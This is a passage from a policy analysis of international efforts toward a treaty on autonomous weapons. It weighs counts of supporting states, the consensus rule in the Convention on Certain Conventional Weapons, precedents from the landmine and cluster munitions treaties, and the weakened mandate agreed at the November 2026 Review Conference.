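Campaigners have encouraged this confusion. Human Rights Watch (2025) referred to a treaty "to ban" killer robots in the title of its May release, but the release describes a treaty with both prohibitions and regulations. *Informal consultations on autonomous weapon systems demonstrate wide support*, Reaching Critical Will's civil society report on the New York meeting, is more precise. It says that most participating states strongly supported a binding instrument, while "several" supported an outright ban on weapons that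 can target human beings or that people cannot meaningfully control. Such a ban would leave other autonomous weapons legal.

Stop Killer Robots (2020) listed only 30 states that had called for a ban. Some governments have since moved towards the two-tier approach, and others have spoken for the first time, so nobody can tell from the 130 how many would back a ban today.

The News International's *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (2026), published the day the Geneva talks ended, makes a different kind of error. It says that the 128 countries agreed on a framework "aimed at regulating or banning" the weapons. But 128 is the number of CCW parties, and their consensus on the text, which is not binding, shows only that nobody present objected. According to Automated Decision Research, 53 states had spoken for themselves in the formal meetings by the last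 scheduled morning. The 128 also include the United States and Russia, which had just weakened the text and do not want a treaty.

### Is the yes-or-no question the right one?

An accurate report of the monitor's figures would still divide governments only by whether they support a binding instrument. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a SIPRI study (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025), found this division misleading. The study drew on confidential interviews with government representatives from all the UN's regional groups and with non-governmental organisations, and on an analysis of policy documents, official statements and earlier reports.

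The interviewees disagreed about much more than the legal form of an instrument. Some thought a treaty would do little without the countries most likely to build these weapons, while others warned against giving a few military powers too much influence over the law. Some would accept a modest political declaration as a first step, but others feared that reluctant governments would use a weak result to claim they had done enough. Positions also depended on who set policy at home, as foreign ministries were more likely to stress humanitarian risks and defence ministries were more likely to stress military usefulness.

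Governments rarely explain this in the meetings, partly because speaking time is short and partly because their policymaking is confidential. Blanchard and Goussac conclude that states may have more room for agreement than their public positions suggest, or that their many different concerns may make agreement harder. In an opinion article in Transformer, *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, Blanchard criticises "ban or bust" thinking and says that only a more open debate will show which is true.

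The interviews are good evidence that the monitor's three categories hide important differences, especially among the undeclared states, but they cannot show how common each view is. The study's account of its method does not give the number of participants, and outsiders cannot check the interviews because they were confidential. The monitor's entries are based on less candid material, but anyone can look up what a government said.

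This also supports the campaign's best reply, which is that governments do not need to settle a treaty's content before they negotiate it, since that is what negotiations are for. In its August 2026 briefing, Stop Killer Robots argued that "further agreement should be reached through the process of negotiations". Governments have stated their support in public, and many have repeated it in regional declarations, at the UN and in Geneva. The campaign also pointed out in November 2025 that some of the states behind Brazil's statement had declared a military interest in autonomous weapons, so the group was not limited to countries with nothing to give up.

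Other weapons treaties give this reply some support. Blanchard and Goussac note that the United Kingdom's decision to back the draft Convention on Cluster Munitions helped win over other states with stockpiles. A count of positions taken before those negotiations would not have included this change.

The reply works for states that have not decided what a treaty should contain, but not for those that support one in principle and want to wait. On timing, the SIPRI interviewees agreed only that states should not decide the next step before the expert group's mandate ended in 2026. Some of the difference between the 130 and the 76 may therefore come from governments that were waiting for the group to finish, and they no longer have that reason to wait.

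## The count as an argument for negotiating outside the Convention

Campaigners also cite the number of supporters to argue that the states that want a treaty should negotiate it outside the CCW, in a forum where no state has a veto. They say that most states want a legally binding instrument, but the CCW works by consensus, so a few opponents can block one there.

Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022) makes this case in the most detail. It gives four reasons for leaving the CCW: the parties had no common goal, any of them could block a decision, they had set no deadlines, and Russia and India had tried to stop non-governmental organisations from speaking. A single state can hold up discussion long before anyone proposes a treaty. In March 2022 Russia refused to adopt the agenda of a five-day meeting because its delegates could not travel to Geneva, ostensibly due to sanctions.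 The experts spent two days on procedure and the other three in closed informal sessions.

The evidence that the consensus rule blocks a treaty is strong, but the case for negotiating outside the Convention also assumes, without saying so, that enough supporters would rather have a treaty without the United States and Russia than keep talking to them. The monitor does not record this preference. When states have mentioned a forum, they have mostly preferred the CCW, as in Brazil's joint statements. According to Human Rights Watch, some CCW parties also worried privately that starting talks elsewhere would look like interfering with the work in Geneva.

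### Three earlier treaties

Human Rights Watch proposed two alternatives. A group of governments can run a stand-alone process under its own rules, or the General Assembly can start negotiations with a resolution. The table shows the three treaties that Human Rights Watch used as models, with the number of parties each had in late 2022.

| Treaty | Route | Support at the start | Parties in 2022 | Major powers outside |
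|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Stand-alone | 75 states met in Ottawa in October 1996 | 164 | China, Russia, United States |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | Stand-alone | 46 states endorsed a declaration in Oslo in February 2007 | 110 | China, Russia, United States |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | General Assembly | 123 states voted for negotiations in 2016 | 68 | All nuclear-armed states |

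The treaties on landmines and cluster munitions both followed failures in the CCW. Its first Review Conference agreed only to amend the protocol on landmines, and 75 states that wanted a ban then met in Ottawa. As the meeting closed, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, challenged them to come back at the end of 1997 to sign a treaty, and 121 states did. At the third Review Conference, in 2006, several states blocked a proposal to negotiate on cluster munitions. Norway announced its own process on the last day, and 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions 15 months after the first meeting in Oslo.

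The 130 states are nearly three times the 46 that started the cluster munitions process. But the states in Ottawa and Oslo had done more than express general support. To attend the Ottawa meeting, a government had to endorse a draft declaration calling for urgent negotiations on a ban. The Oslo declaration set the end of 2008 as the deadline for concluding a treaty. To take full part in the final negotiations of either treaty, a state had to sign a further commitment to conclude it. States need no comparable commitment to be counted by the monitor, so campaigners cannot assume that its 130 states are as committed as the 46 were.

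The comparison with the nuclear treaty is closer, because a General Assembly process needs votes rather than signatures on a declaration. Palestine and the Holy See cannot vote in the Assembly, but even if both are among the 130, the other 128 states would exceed the 123 that launched the nuclear negotiations. That assumes all 128 would vote for a treaty conference, which would go further than any Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons so far.

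The number of states that support a treaty at the start is also a poor predictor of how many will join. The nuclear treaty began with the most support and had the fewest parties in 2022, partly because it was the newest. In each of the two stand-alone processes, a government announced a plan and a small core group did much of the work. Norway's core group on cluster munitions had six other members, who hosted conferences and drafted texts. A list of supporters does not show whether any of them is prepared to do this.

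All three negotiations allowed a two-thirds majority to decide matters of substance. Participants in the two stand-alone processes never needed to vote, but the possibility of a vote gave them a reason to compromise. The nuclear treaty went to a vote because the Netherlands objected to the final text. Under a consensus rule, that objection would have stopped the treaty.

### Campaigners and the choice of forum

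In 2022 Human Rights Watch wanted states to start a process outside the CCW as soon as possible. In 2024 the Stop Killer Robots campaign supported a General Assembly resolution on consultations in New York. By May 2025 the campaign was complaining, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), that states had not agreed on a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument "in any forum".

Stop Killer Robots' position then became more flexible. Its *Will states take the next step in 2026?* (2025) called the goal of a binding instrument "ultimately more important than the forum" and asked states to consider all their options. The campaign described the CCW as an important part of international law but reported that its annual meeting that November had shrunk to half an hour of administrative decisions. The parties had struggled to find a country willing to chair it.

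In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots still held this view but asked first for a mandate to negotiate a CCW protocol. Human Rights Watch had given up on the CCW in 2022, but on 12 November, in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), it urged states to take decisive action at the CCW's Review Conference.

This is less of a reversal than it looks, since Human Rights Watch had already written in 2022 that the goal mattered more than the forum. It changed its view of where a treaty was possible, probably because growing support for the Geneva text made the CCW look more promising. The same total has appeared alongside calls both to leave the CCW and to use it.

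### Article 8

The CCW has a procedure that does not require consensus at the start. As Stop Killer Robots explained to governments in August 2026, Article 8 allows one or more states to propose a new protocol in writing to the UN Secretary-General, who then asks all the parties for their views. If a majority agrees, at least 65 of the 128, he convenes a negotiating conference open to every state, including those outside the CCW.

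Article 8 clearly removes the veto over starting negotiations, but a state may still be able to veto the resulting protocol. The article requires the conference to adopt a new protocol "in the same manner as this Convention". States adopted the convention by consensus in 1980, so an opponent could argue that a new protocol needs consensus too. Supporters could reply that the phrase leaves the conference free to set its own voting rule, and that a two-thirds rule is common in treaty negotiations.

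Any protocol the conference adopted would need the consent of only 20 states to enter into force and would bind only the states that accepted it. The threshold for holding the conference is therefore much harder to meet than the threshold for bringing a protocol into force.

A count of supporters would also be most useful for this procedure, as long as it covers only CCW parties. The 70 parties ready to negotiate from the Geneva text would be enough to call a conference. So would the 98 states that the campaign counted at the Review Conference, unless many of them were only "open to" a protocol. But each would have to tell the Secretary-General that it wanted a conference, knowing that Russia and the United States objected, and some governments that support a treaty in speeches might decline.

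### The American case against a treaty

In its working paper of 4 November 2026, which Edwards quotes, the United States maintains that the law of armed conflict already applies to autonomous weapons, so a new treaty is unnecessary. It took a similar position in 2024, when it told the Secretary-General that states should spell out how the existing rules apply to these weapons. By then, it had already proposed draft articles for this purpose with several other countries.

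Human Rights Watch responds that a treaty would be more specific and easier to enforce than voluntary rules. A treaty could also cover the development and production of the weapons, whereas the law of armed conflict deals mainly with their use. The disagreement is therefore partly about whether governments should restrict a weapon before anyone uses it.

The American paper also denies that anyone has shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate or excessively injurious, the usual grounds for a CCW protocol, and adds that "appropriate use of autonomous functions" can reduce the risk to civilians. This is a serious objection to banning all autonomous weapons, but a much weaker one to the two-tier approach, because the second tier would regulate weapons that remain legal, and someone has to decide what "appropriate use" means.

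The paper's claim that non-binding rules are quicker than a treaty is fair for updating rules, since amending a treaty is slow, but less convincing for adopting them. Edwards reports that the United States wanted the expert group to spend five more years on a non-binding instrument, while the landmine and cluster munitions processes each produced a treaty in about 15 months or less.

The separate legal regimes that the paper warns of already exist within the CCW. In 2022, when the CCW had 126 parties, Human Rights Watch found that between 96 and 119 states had joined each of the convention's five protocols. A sixth protocol would add to these existing differences.

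### A treaty without the main military powers

Others object that a treaty would do little if the countries most likely to build autonomous weapons stayed outside it. The monitor's total is not evidence against this objection, because every government counts equally in it.

The twelve opponents are only 6% of the 195 states on the monitor's list, but by SIPRI's estimates for 2024 they accounted for more than half of world military spending, even without an estimate for North Korea. The United States alone accounted for about 37%. China, which supports an instrument only once states agree on definitions, accounted for about another 12%. If China and the opponents all stayed out of the treaty, the states outside it would account for more than two thirds of the total.

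Military spending is a crude measure of who will make these weapons, because a small drone that recognises targets is far cheaper than a warship and many countries can build one. Some large spenders, such as Germany, also support an instrument. Still, measured by spending, the two thirds of states that support one hold much less than two thirds of military power.

The opponents also have more influence in the discussions, as they made up eight of the 26 states that Automated Decision Research found most active in March 2026. A new forum could outvote them, but unless they chose to attend, it would lose much of the technical and military knowledge they bring.

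Human Rights Watch replied that more than half of the countries with cluster munitions, and two thirds of those that had produced or used them, took part in the negotiations to ban them. It also argued that the absence of nuclear-armed states from the nuclear negotiations had helped, because nobody there opposed ambitious provisions. These replies are in tension, since one treats the presence of states with the weapons as an advantage and the other treats their absence as one. States that take part in negotiations also may not join the resulting treaty. The United States took part in the landmine negotiations, failed to get the exceptions it wanted and did not join.

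More importantly, a treaty can change the behaviour of states that never join it by making a weapon disreputable. In 2022, Human Rights Watch wrote that many of the 47 non-members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions with stocks of the weapons were taking them out of service, and that nobody had reported any use by a member. It also credited the landmine treaty with stigmatising mines even though 33 countries had not joined.

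The war in Ukraine has since weakened this evidence. Russia, which joined neither treaty, has used both weapons there. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the Mine Ban Treaty, citing the threat from Russia, and Lithuania has also left the Convention on Cluster Munitions. States that feel fairly safe can follow a norm for years and then abandon it when a neighbour that never accepted it becomes dangerous.

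Autonomous weapons may also be harder to stigmatise. Investigators can find a landmine or an unexploded submunition on the ground and identify it. A drone that selects its own targets may look the same as one a person is flying and differ only in a software setting. A treaty could still influence what companies build and what allies are willing to buy, but outsiders would find it harder to catch a non-member using the weapon.

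### The November 2026 Review Conference

The first proposals for the conference came from states that wanted a treaty within the CCW. Magnus Løvold, who writes for the pro-treaty newsletter Spoiler Alert, reported in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (2026) that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to draft a protocol.

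On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower version, with 15 days of negotiations in each of 2027 and 2028. According to Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026), Stop Killer Robots wanted a one-year deadline and called any mandate that aimed at less than a protocol "a meaningless waste of resources that states should reject".

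Six days later, 163 states voted in the First Committee for a resolution that called on the CCW to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". Five voted against (Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States) and nine abstained. The resolution called for negotiations more directly than the earlier ones had, but the quoted phrase again left open whether the instrument should be binding.

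On the opening day, The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) predicted that both countries would resist negotiations on binding rules. In a video message, Guterres urged the delegates to move towards a binding instrument. Deen (2026), in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, reported that "more than 120 Member States" attended. A careless reader could confuse this attendance figure with the campaign's older count of supporting states.

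*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed during the week. Russia blocked the agenda on Monday, as it had in March 2022. A clear majority still backed Schialer's proposal, and about a dozen states supported the faster timetable. By Thursday evening, delegates had put the proposal's main provisions in square brackets, which mark wording still in dispute. On Friday they discussed a "framework protocol", a term few of them seemed to understand.

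The majority made several concessions during the night. The protocol became an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the draft still contained a commitment to negotiate an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both the commitment to negotiate and the prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions were gone.

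Løvold's account of the closed sessions relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but the conference president, Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, confirmed to AFP that the verb had changed. States agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" over the next two years but did not decide whether it would be binding.

The New Indian Express reported that Thöni expected the work to clarify which weapons the law of armed conflict forbids and which ones states can regulate. This sounds like the two-tier approach, but the final mandate does not commit states to it. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributed the weaker agreement to opposition from large arms producers, including Israel, Russia and the United States.

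Stop Killer Robots said the mandate "fails to chart a clear path towards a legally binding instrument", and Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch called the outcome "disappointing". Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute blamed the consensus principle for "an empty agreement". When the conference opened, his colleague Anna Hehir had urged states to use every mechanism "both within and beyond" the CCW process. Løvold concluded that states serious about rules would now have to pursue them elsewhere.

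The result supports the campaigners' complaint about the consensus rule, since a majority could not keep the word "negotiate". But the rule also let any supporter of a treaty reject the weaker mandate. The campaign had asked them to do so, and none did. They evidently preferred a weak process to no process, at least that night. Some may now want to wait until the process ends in 2028 before they try anything else.

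States that accept the mandate can still act sooner. In 1996, states that wanted to ban landmines began the Ottawa process only months after the CCW adopted a weaker protocol. Belgium warned in October that failure to agree a treaty mandate would weaken confidence in the CCW. Norway announced a negotiating process outside the convention on the last day of the 2006 conference, but as of early December 2026 no government appears to have done the same.
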